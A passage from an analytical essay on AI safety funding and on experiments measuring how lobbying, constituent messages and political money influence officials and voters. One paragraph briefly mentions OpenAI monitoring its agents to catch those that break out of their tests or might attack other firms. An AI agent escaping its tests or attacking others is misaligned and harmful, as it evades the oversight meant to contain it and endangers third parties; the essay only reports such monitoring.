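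Some of the other forecasts are weaker. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it has since taken down, and a later job posting said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare and democracy. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, one of the smaller funders, Manifund lists $40 million based on private communications, but the estimate in its own grants database is $25 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is among the most reliable because the fund publishes every recommendation, but the figure still fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement.

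Even allowing for these problems, the predicted growth is large. If Coefficient meets its forecast and every other funder gives only half the amount predicted in the list, the total will still be about $1.4 billion, two and a half times the 2025 figure. Funders also give to one another, so some money is counted twice, but Manifund does not expect this to change the overall picture much.

The field depends on Moskovitz even more than Coefficient's share suggests, since he is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Coefficient has begun to draw on other donors, who supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

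### Governments and companies

For governments, the table covers only research grants. It leaves out the salaries and running costs of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office, so it does not show whether governments or philanthropists spend more. The Alignment Project also has private backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation Schmidt Sciences, so counting its whole £27 million as government spending would overstate what the British government pays. How much each of these four gave is not public.

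A government's budget is a poor guide to what it can do. For example, senators removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill by voting, which cost the Treasury almost nothing. Staff may matter more than money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that governments' AI safety institutes have found it hard to keep people. Berger was arguing for a larger role for philanthropy, so he is not a neutral source, but he also suggested that regulators could later hire the experts whom foundations pay for now.

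The company figures in the table are for gifts to outsiders, which are small. Nvidia gives computing power that it values at $50 million a year. The Frontier Model Forum's fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the Financial Times's count, or roughly $390 for every dollar that the thirteen philanthropic funders expect to give. OpenAI alone is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. At that rate, it burns as much in about 15 days as the philanthropic funders expect to give in a year.

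These ratios don't compare spending on safety with spending on capability. Most of the capital spending pays for data centres, which serve ordinary customers and can also run safety tests. The philanthropic total leaves out companies' own safety teams, whose costs are hard to separate from other spending because the same research often makes a model both safer and more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that companies could sell.

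OpenAI's costly new monitoring of its agents presents the same difficulty. The company could call this a safety cost, because the monitors are there to catch agents that break out of their tests, or a cost of doing business, because few customers would buy an agent that might attack other firms. A company can therefore report more safety spending without doing anything differently. It can also reduce risk in ways that don't appear as safety spending, such as delaying a release.

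### Staff

Manifund estimates that the thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety grants, or about $13 million of expected 2026 giving per staff member. About 75 of the 140 work for Coefficient. Only 43 of those are on teams that make AI grants, and the rest are a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had publicly named only three people in its AI programme, for an estimated $250 million of grants, although it was hiring.

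Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. If so, an experienced grantmaker who joins could be worth far more than a donation equal to their salary. That value depends only on how much the grantmaker improves where the money goes, so the figure of $13 million per person does not measure it. Rowe makes the same argument about people who influence donors.

The number of people this money supports is harder to estimate. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a researcher, $1.85 billion would pay for about 9,250 years of work, and the grant to Resolution alone for 800. The true numbers must be lower, because grants also pay for computing power and higher salaries, and many cover several years. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has tried to bring in more people by paying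 them to change careers. Between May, when the programme began, and November 2026, it made 95 such grants, averaging about $59,000. Some recipients would presumably have moved into the field without the money, so only the others count towards the programme's impact.

Spending and staff numbers don't measure how much the risk has fallen. Coefficient calls its dollar figures a proxy. It gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and the following year Redwood helped find the vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Berger told Smith that this kind of infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Even if he is right, a donor would still need to know whether OpenAI would have found the same vulnerabilities later, and what harm they might have caused in the meantime. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, the whole $1.85 billion would pay for itself if it lowered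 the risk by just 0.03 basis points. That reduction is far too small to detect, so funders have to judge their grants by intermediate results, such as vulnerabilities found or people trained.

### Money that has not arrived yet

Much larger sums may be coming from the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the biggest single holding. A tax filing valued its stake at $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The stake has probably grown since, because investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. But the foundation cannot yet sell its shares on a public market because OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, according to Інше ТВ's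 *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The foundation has paid out a tiny amount by comparison. It gave $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. The table shows nothing for AI safety because the 2025 grants went to areas such as job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approved grants equal about 0.6 per cent of its stake at the end of 2025. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is exempt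 from the US rule that generally makes private foundations pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which in its case would be over $8 billion.

Only part of its giving concerns severe risks from AI. The foundation also funds disease research and community groups, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants under this programme, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The $250 million in the table is therefore a guess, and it covers more than AI safety.

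Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its wealth is closer to becoming cash. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) divides the promised money into three parts. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has not said when the fund will distribute them. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company has promised to match these pledges with roughly another $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares are in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities, and these funds have no deadline to pay out.

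The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their shares is the least certain of the three parts. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price in October. At Anthropic's public offering price a few weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell all their shares. As the share price dropped between 19 and 23 November, the value of the other two parts fell by $12 billion, more than six times what the thirteen funders expect to give in all of 2026.

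Anthropic's commitments so far don't clearly show where the rest of the money might go. The company has promised $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area. Amodei counts serious economic disruption among the severe risks from AI, so the work on jobs would qualify as AI risk spending under his definition, though most of the funders in the table would probably not count it. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Individual employees may have other priorities, and charities working on global health and animal welfare already hope for a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

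Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that wealth from the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 5 per cent of that went to AI risk, it would match the whole $1.85 billion forecast for 2026. She assumes that the new donors will spend quickly, but earlier donors often have not. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Berger, whose organisation hopes to advise many of the new donors, said he had "basically no idea" how much would come.

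Past growth in funding also matters to someone deciding whether to give now. The increase from $566 million to $1.85 billion a year reduced the marginal value of a dollar by about 70 per cent if benefits rise with the logarithm of yearly funding, or by about 45 per cent if they rise with its square root. Both figures assume that the amount of useful work to be done has stayed the same, but it has probably grown as AI systems have become more capable. If new donors doubled the current total, the marginal value would fall by a further 50 per cent under logarithmic returns or 29 per cent under square-root returns.

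This is a reason to give before the new money arrives, while funding is still scarce. Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument for its own growth, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. But an organisation that hires now because it expects Anthropic's employees to pay the salaries later takes a serious risk. The Bankman-Fried money that Cook and Corlouer included in their model was gone a month after they published it.

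## Experiments on what moves officials and voters

If the new donors do give, some of their money will probably go towards changing the minds of officials and voters. It is hard to tell from records of gifts and lobbying whether that works, because groups tend to approach politicians who already agree with them. A legislator who takes a donor's money and then votes for the donor's bill might have voted for it anyway. Researchers get round this by choosing at random which officials receive an email, a briefing or a request for a meeting. They use the officials left out to estimate what the others would have done without the contact, so the difference between the two groups directly measures the contact's effect.

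### Getting an official's attention

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email every state legislator in the United States, about 7,300 in all. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only introduced the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics and social effects. The researchers then counted clicks on the links, along with sign-ups and attendance at a webinar on AI.

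*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) found that expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the plain introduction. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective, and the ethical version did as well as the economic one. These increases are relative, so if 5 per cent of offices had responded to the plain introduction, for instance, stories would have brought that to 6.7 per cent, or 17 more offices in every thousand.

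Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, and so did those in states with less experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a dilemma for advocates, because the legislatures with the least access to information are also the hardest to reach by email.

A click takes a second and commits a legislator to nothing. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few politicians had a position on AI. State AI bills often drew support from both parties between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that this was partly because neither party yet owned the issue and both deferred to academic experts. Since then, lobbying has become better coordinated, and AI has become entangled in older disputes between the parties. A legislator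 who opens a similar email today may already have a party line on AI and many messages from both sides. Even before these changes, when the researchers behind the experiment emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 to ask for their views on AI, only 129 offices, fewer than one in fifty, completed the survey.

The effect of an advocate's story may depend on whose story it is. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes trials in which researchers emailed lawmakers a fact sheet on substance use. More lawmakers clicked on it when the senders described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Fewer clicked when the story was about someone else than when there was no story. The story of Robert Williams's arrest was also about someone else, yet Schiff and Schiff's stories did no worse than their expert information,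 so the Penn State result may not hold for every subject. If it does hold for AI, a researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a model would do better to write to legislators personally than to leave it to an advocacy group.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment on whether describing constituents as donors helps them get meetings with members of Congress. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All 191 were from the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, the group had found about a dozen supporters who had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these people as "local campaign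 donors". The emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents" and were otherwise the same. The results are below.

| Most senior person the office offered | "Donors" | "Constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The percentages in the top row represent 8 of 64 offices and 3 of 127. Kalla and Broockman calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, but with so few meetings the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the estimate is accurate, a group would have to send about ten such requests to gain one extra meeting with a member or chief of staff.

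The emails did not mention how much anyone had given, or to whom, so the experiment doesn't show what a $3,500 gift would buy. Anyone who had given $50 to a campaign could truthfully use the same words. Kalla and Broockman expect that people who give large cheques directly to a legislator get at least as much special treatment. They also concede that offices might have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

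The meetings had no detectable effect on support for the bill. Only nine of the 191 legislators cosponsored it during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of the nine had never answered the request. Nine is too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and the House never voted on the bill. The experiment therefore shows that donors get better access, but not how much that access influences legislators.

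### Changing what an official does

The clearest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment run with the country's national association of municipalities at a convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The session covered trials of such letters, including one in Peru that had raised tax compliance by about 10 per cent. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending reminders.

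About 32 per cent of the uninvited municipalities were using the policy. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by just under 4 points, or about 33 extra municipalities out of 881. That is a large effect for a session that lasted less than an hour.

In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues tested how research changes beliefs. The officials received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and most moved their estimates towards the result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They also gave too little weight to sample size. By the researchers' rough calculation, officials gave a large Colombian study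 1.8 times the weight of a small Jamaican one, when the difference in sample size justified almost 11 times. If legislators reason in the same way, a small early study of an AI danger could influence them far more than its sample size justifies. This would make it easier for researchers to get legislators' attention, but also to mislead them.

Reminder letters were an unusually easy case, as Hjort and colleagues acknowledge. They cost little, provoke no obvious opposition, bring in money that mayors want, and can be ordered by a mayor alone. The sponsor of an AI safety bill has to win majorities in two chambers and usually a governor's support, against companies that may pay to defeat it. The mayors also heard the findings from an association they already trusted. The trial cannot rule out that they were responding to a good idea and would have done the same without evidence for it.

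Legislators sometimes vote differently after receiving new information, particularly about their own voters' views. Before a special session in New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 residents about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely" to vote with their constituents, according to the abstract quoted by Washington Monthly. A funder could pay for similar district polls on AI. These would lead legislators to vote more in line with their constituents' views, so they would help an AI safety bill only in districts where voters favoured it.

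Messages from constituents may work for the same reason. Daniel Bergan, of Michigan State University, ran a randomised trial of an email campaign to lobby state legislators and called its effect "substantial", as quoted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). Bergan's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015) reports a later trial, in which legislators who received at least one phone call from a constituent were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support a bill. The effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

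Two trials are weak evidence on which to base a large campaign. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reviews them along with surveys and observational studies and concludes that all the evidence favours such campaigns but none of it is strong. The post's model estimates that changing the outcome of one vote takes 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. If each message takes five minutes, volunteers would need about 1,400 hours for Michigan and 183,000 hours, or about 92 working years, for Congress. By this estimate, Congress takes about 130 times as much effort to influence as a state legislature, although state laws cover fewer people and the federal government may try to override them.

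Professional lobbyists had less influence on legislators than the constituents in Bergan's study. In *Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four experiments over three years in two state legislatures, working with a citizen advocate, a company's or group's own lobbyist and the president of a trade association. In each experiment, the lobbyist gave expert information about a pending bill to randomly chosen legislators. This had no detectable effect on whether the legislators cosponsored the bills or supported them on social media. The same information did influence legislators when a member of the legislature's own staff provided it.

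Bergan's results can be reconciled with these. A legislator can learn something useful about the next election from a constituent's call, even if the caller knows nothing about the bill. A lobbyist offers facts about the bill, which the legislator has reason to distrust because the lobbyist wants it to pass. The staff member has the same facts but no obvious client. The outcomes also differ, because legislators can choose whether to cosponsor a bill or praise it online, but those present for a vote usually have to take a side. The lobbyists probably didn't fail merely because they were strangers, since some of them presumably already knew some of the legislators.

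The staff result is the most useful of these findings for a foundation. If it holds for AI, paying a technical expert to work inside a legislature for a year could achieve more than spending the same money on a lobbyist, and tax law may restrict it less. But the result rests on one set of experiments, and legislators might come to distrust staff whose salaries an advocacy funder pays.

None of these trials tested a working relationship built over years. Researchers can randomise an email or a single briefing, but they can't easily assign a legislator a trusted adviser for a decade. The null result for lobbyists therefore applies to information provided once, and long-serving lobbyists may earn their fees through work that the result doesn't cover, such as drafting a bill before anyone else has seen it.

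Constituents' messages may also be losing their influence. When writing to a legislator took effort, a large number of messages was a fair sign that many voters cared. In a survey of state legislators, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* finds that the number of messages made no difference on prominent issues and worked against the senders on obscure ones. AI has made messages even easier to produce. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) cites earlier research showing that legislators largely cannot tell letters written by machines from those written by people. A legislator who knows this may discount all written messages, including those people wrote themselves, in which case a phone call or a visit would be a better use of a supporter's time.

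### Persuading voters

Donors can also try to change who holds office. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments in which campaigns contacted or advertised to randomly chosen voters. The average effect on voters' candidate preferences in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and also found an average effect of zero.

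This is probably because most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, so a leaflet or a canvasser's visit tells them little new. The political science website PoliSciData summarises two exceptions. Campaigns sometimes persuade people when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spends heavily on finding the voters who would object to them. Campaigns can also persuade people long before election day, but that effect tends to fade before anyone votes.

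An average effect of zero is also consistent with some campaigns gaining votes and others losing them. In 2016 Working America, a group that canvasses voters, ran early experiments to find out which people its conversations persuaded, and then concentrated on similar people. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have. The paper presents this case as an example of success, so a typical campaign should expect a smaller gain.

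These results are discouraging for groups like Public First and Leading the Future, which spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. But they leave open how such spending affects primaries, where the candidates usually belong to the same party and a voter may know nothing else about them. They also cover only persuasion, and a campaign can win by getting its existing supporters to vote.

Political money might influence legislators without moving voters. Kalla and Broockman suggest that legislators treat donors well partly to discourage them from funding an opponent. A legislator who believes that a super PAC could end their career may avoid offending it, whether or not its advertisements work. If so, experiments on voters understate how much influence both AI groups gained from their spending, and the two groups' threats may partly cancel out.

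Advocates who want public support for AI rules also have to contend with the fact that few people feel threatened by a catastrophe they have never seen. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an attempt to make distant policy risks feel closer, using science funding as the subject. In a pre-registered experiment with 1,007 American adults, one group spent about six minutes writing with an AI system about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. All three groups answered two questions on how close the issue felt and two on policy. The method may not work for loss of control over AI, which is far harder to imagine than a late doctor's appointment, but it might suit more familiar dangers,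 such as a cyberattack on a local hospital.

### From votes to risk

How much a reliable effect on votes matters depends on how close the vote is. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 legislators, 45 will certainly support an AI safety bill, 45 will certainly oppose it and ten are undecided, each with an even chance of voting yes. The bill needs 51 votes, so at least six of the ten must support it, which has a 38 per cent chance of happening. If phone calls raised each undecided legislator's chance of voting yes from 50 to 61 per cent, which is Bergan's estimate read as percentage points, the bill's chance of passing would rise to 66 per cent. If 60 legislators were certain to oppose the bill, the same calls could not change the outcome, because the bill would fail even if all ten undecided legislators supported it.

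Bills can also fail for reasons other than a lack of votes. Utah's HB 286 failed after the White House intervened. It did not lack sympathetic legislators in the Utah House, so doubling their number would not have addressed the cause.

If the law in the first chamber would lower the risk of catastrophe by one basis point, the phone calls reduce the risk by an expected 0.28 basis points, because they raise the law's chance of passing by 28 percentage points. The experiments can help estimate the effect on the law's chance of passing, but they provide no evidence about how much the law would lower the risk. A mayor who adopts reminder letters can look up how much extra tax they bring in, because researchers have compared taxpayers who got a letter with taxpayers who did not. The same comparison for a catastrophe would need many separate worlds, some with the law and some without. A researcher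 would need about 75 million worlds in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 5 per cent to 4.99 per cent at the usual standard of statistical significance.

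## Statistical studies of lobbying, political money and research funding

Researchers cannot randomly assign a billion-dollar tax break or a decade of lobbying, so they have to rely on records of what companies spent and what they got. These records are misleading because companies choose where to lobby. Suppose a trade association lobbies for ten bills that each have a 60 per cent chance of passing and ignores ten that each have a 10 per cent chance. Even if its lobbying achieves nothing, the bills it supported will pass about six times as often as the others.

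Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008. None of the policies that the energy industry ignored became law. Of the policies with lobbyists only in support, 8.4 per cent became law, compared with 13.8 per cent of those with lobbyists on both sides. The higher rate for contested policies is more likely to arise because companies fight a policy only when it has a real chance than because opposition helps it to pass.

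Selection can also hide an effect of spending. If companies spend most when they are most likely to lose, they will often lose after spending heavily, even if the money improved their chances.

### Returns to lobbying

The most striking estimate, which does not correct for selection, comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, by Alexander, Mazza and Scholz. The paper studied the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004, which gave multinational companies a one-time cut in the tax on profits they brought home from abroad, from 35 per cent to just over 5 per cent. It found that companies saved more than $220 in tax for every $1 they spent on lobbying. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained over $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009). Mazza told the newspaper that the estimate was conservative, because it counted all the companies' tax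 lobbying in the period, but also that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

The calculation treats the whole tax saving as the result of lobbying. If the act would have passed without Eli Lilly's lobbyists, the company would have saved the same $2 billion without lobbying. Its expected gain from lobbying is $2 billion multiplied by the amount that lobbying raised the act's chance of passing. A rise of 0.43 percentage points would have covered the cost, but the tax records cannot show whether the rise was 0.43 points, 40 points or zero. The calculation also starts from a law that passed, so it omits the money companies spent lobbying for tax breaks they never got.

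*Lobbying and Taxes*, in the American Journal of Political Science, covers every US firm with public financial statements, so it doesn't rely on a single lobbying success. It reports that firms that spend 1 per cent more on lobbying pay an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. An effect that large is hard to believe, since 10 per cent more lobbying would cut a firm's tax rate by roughly 5 to 16 points. A firm may also lobby to protect a tax break it already expects, so comparing lobbying in one year with taxes in the next doesn't remove the selection problem.

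*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues for four years, whether or not anything happened. Sixty per cent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The side with more lobbyists, more political donations and a bigger budget won only half the time, according to Endeavors, a university research magazine. Having allies inside government, such as committee chairs, predicted success better than money did.

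A campaign that stopped spending might still do worse. Rich groups tend to attract rich opponents, so their efforts partly cancel out, and a side that gave up might lose every time. "It's not that money doesn't matter," Baumgartner told the magazine. He thinks the political system already favours the wealthy.

His view helps explain an apparent contradiction that the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) describes. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that, across 1,779 policy questions, the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted what government did much better than public opinion did. Gilens and Page measured whose wishes policy follows, while Baumgartner's team measured whether extra resources win a particular fight. If existing law suits the strongest lobbies, they mostly need to prevent changes,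 and they can do that without outspending anyone.

Kang dealt with selection by modelling the decision to lobby. In the model, four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) each decide whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, based on the policy's initial chance of passing, its value to them and what their rivals will do. Kang then fitted the model to actual lobbying and lawmaking. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.054 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.4), but the average return on lobbying spending was between 137 and 152 per cent.

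The coal coalition's figures show how a tiny effect can produce such a return. An energy policy was worth an average of $802 million to the coalition, which spent $291,588 on each policy it lobbied on. It would break even if its lobbying raised the policy's chance by 0.036 percentage points:

0.00036 × $802 million ≈ $290,000

A rise of 0.09 percentage points would be worth about $722,000. After subtracting the cost, the coalition would gain about $430,000, a return of 148 per cent, close to Kang's estimate of 146 per cent for coal. The coalition could expect its lobbying to change the outcome in about one of every 1,100 such campaigns.

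The average return is a poor guide to the value of the next dollar. Lobbying reports do not show how much a company spent on each policy, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends until its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar. Under that assumption, a coalition gains nothing by spending more, however high its average return. The policy values also come from the model, but they pass a rough check. Among 27 policies that named a sum of government money, most of them for renewable energy, the average was $736 million. The model's estimate for a policy directly relevant to the renewables coalition was $770 million.

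Kang also calculated the most that a coalition could achieve if it were the only one lobbying:

| Spending by the only coalition | Largest rise in a policy's chance if it supports the policy | Largest fall if it opposes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | 0.120 points |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | 0.399 points |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | 1.191 points |

Spending $3 million instead of $66,000, or 45 times as much, only triples the effect. Opposing a policy is about 24 times as effective as supporting it. One reason, according to Baumgartner and his co-authors, is that supporters have to win in committee, on the floor and with the president, while opponents need to win only once. A *Nature Climate Change* study of the 2009 climate bill likewise found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain,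 according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

The factor of 24 is much less certain than the direction. The confidence interval for the effect of $3 million of opposition runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.1, and Kang reports that the gap between supporters and opponents may disappear if the model uses a different formula.

### What AI companies spend, and whether these results apply to them

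Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They received $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Together with Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, those three companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

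Frontier developers that make little besides AI spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their budgets are growing fast. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both broke those records in the second quarter, with $1.97 million and $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, but Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that the biggest technology companies also lobby on issues such as privacy, trade and digital taxes.

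A safety charity that uses the IRS's sliding scale can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, less than Anthropic now spends in a quarter. But companies don't all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the company's chief executive has called for binding rules. Federal lobbying reports also omit much political spending. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action in 2026, about eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

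Tax and energy are imperfect guides to AI. A company can calculate what a tax cut is worth to it, and the energy industry had long-established trade associations with fairly predictable positions. AI companies disagree with one another about regulation, and the White House has even intervened in a state legislature to stop a bill. Kang warns against applying the energy results to other issues. The model also covers only formally introduced policies, so it misses lobbying over which proposals legislators make, which could be the most important kind in a field with few existing laws.

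The advantage of defending existing law probably applies to AI too, because an AI bill has to pass through the same committees, chambers and president as an energy bill. This usually hurts people who want new safety rules, but in July 2025 it helped them because they only had to stop a proposed change, the moratorium on state AI laws. A funder with a limited budget might therefore do more good by blocking a harmful bill than by promoting an equally important useful one.

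Promoting a bill could be worthwhile even at Kang's low rates. Suppose that $3 million of lobbying raises an AI safety law's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points, and that the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by one basis point. The lobbying would then lower the risk by an expected 0.0005 basis points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures value a one-basis-point reduction at about $65 billion, so the lobbying would be worth about $32.5 million, more than ten times its cost. But the one basis point is a guess, whereas the coal coalition has a fair idea of what a subsidy is worth to it. If the law would lower the risk by less than about 0.09 basis points, the lobbying would cost more than it was worth.

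### Charitable gifts as influence

Companies can also seek influence through charity, which lobbying reports don't cover. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) studied the foundations of large US corporations. For each company and legislator, they counted the issues the company lobbied on that the legislator's committees also handled. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the legislator's district. The researchers compared the same company and district over time, so a company's lasting loyalty to its home town cannot explain the increase. The company's PAC donations followed the same pattern.

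To estimate how much charitable giving was political, Bertrand and her co-authors compared how strongly charitable gifts and PAC money responded to the number of shared issues. A 10 per cent rise in that number was associated with 0.4 per cent more charitable giving and 6.4 per cent more PAC money. If all PAC money is political, the political share of charitable giving is 0.040 ÷ 0.637, or 6.3 per cent. That share of the $18 billion US companies gave to charity in 2014 is about $1.13 billion, which is 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates and 35 per cent of what was spent on lobbying. The estimate assumes that a committee seat makes both kinds of gift more useful to the same degree. If it helps PAC gifts twice as much, the political share doubles to 12.6 per cent. The researchers did not measure what the companies got in return.

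A company that funds a nonprofit may gain an ally that looks independent. US agencies have to publish most proposed rules and consider the public's comments before finalising them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) analysed these comments from 2003 to 2016. A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's. When a company and a nonprofit its foundation had funded both commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

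Companies may be buying these comments, or they may be giving money to groups that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to take part. Bertrand and colleagues found that a given company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a gift than at other times. The second explanation fits this result only if companies time their gifts very precisely to moments of agreement. Even if they do, a regulator who doesn't know about the gift will overestimate how much independent support the company has.

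AI companies now pay for outside safety research and for staff at nonprofits, so the same question arises when the recipients comment on AI rules, as it does for groups with philanthropic funding. A legislator who hears the same advice from five AI safety groups may take it for five separate opinions, even if Coefficient Giving funds all five groups. The groups may well have reached their views independently, but the legislator can't judge this without knowing who funds them.

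### Paying researchers to change direction

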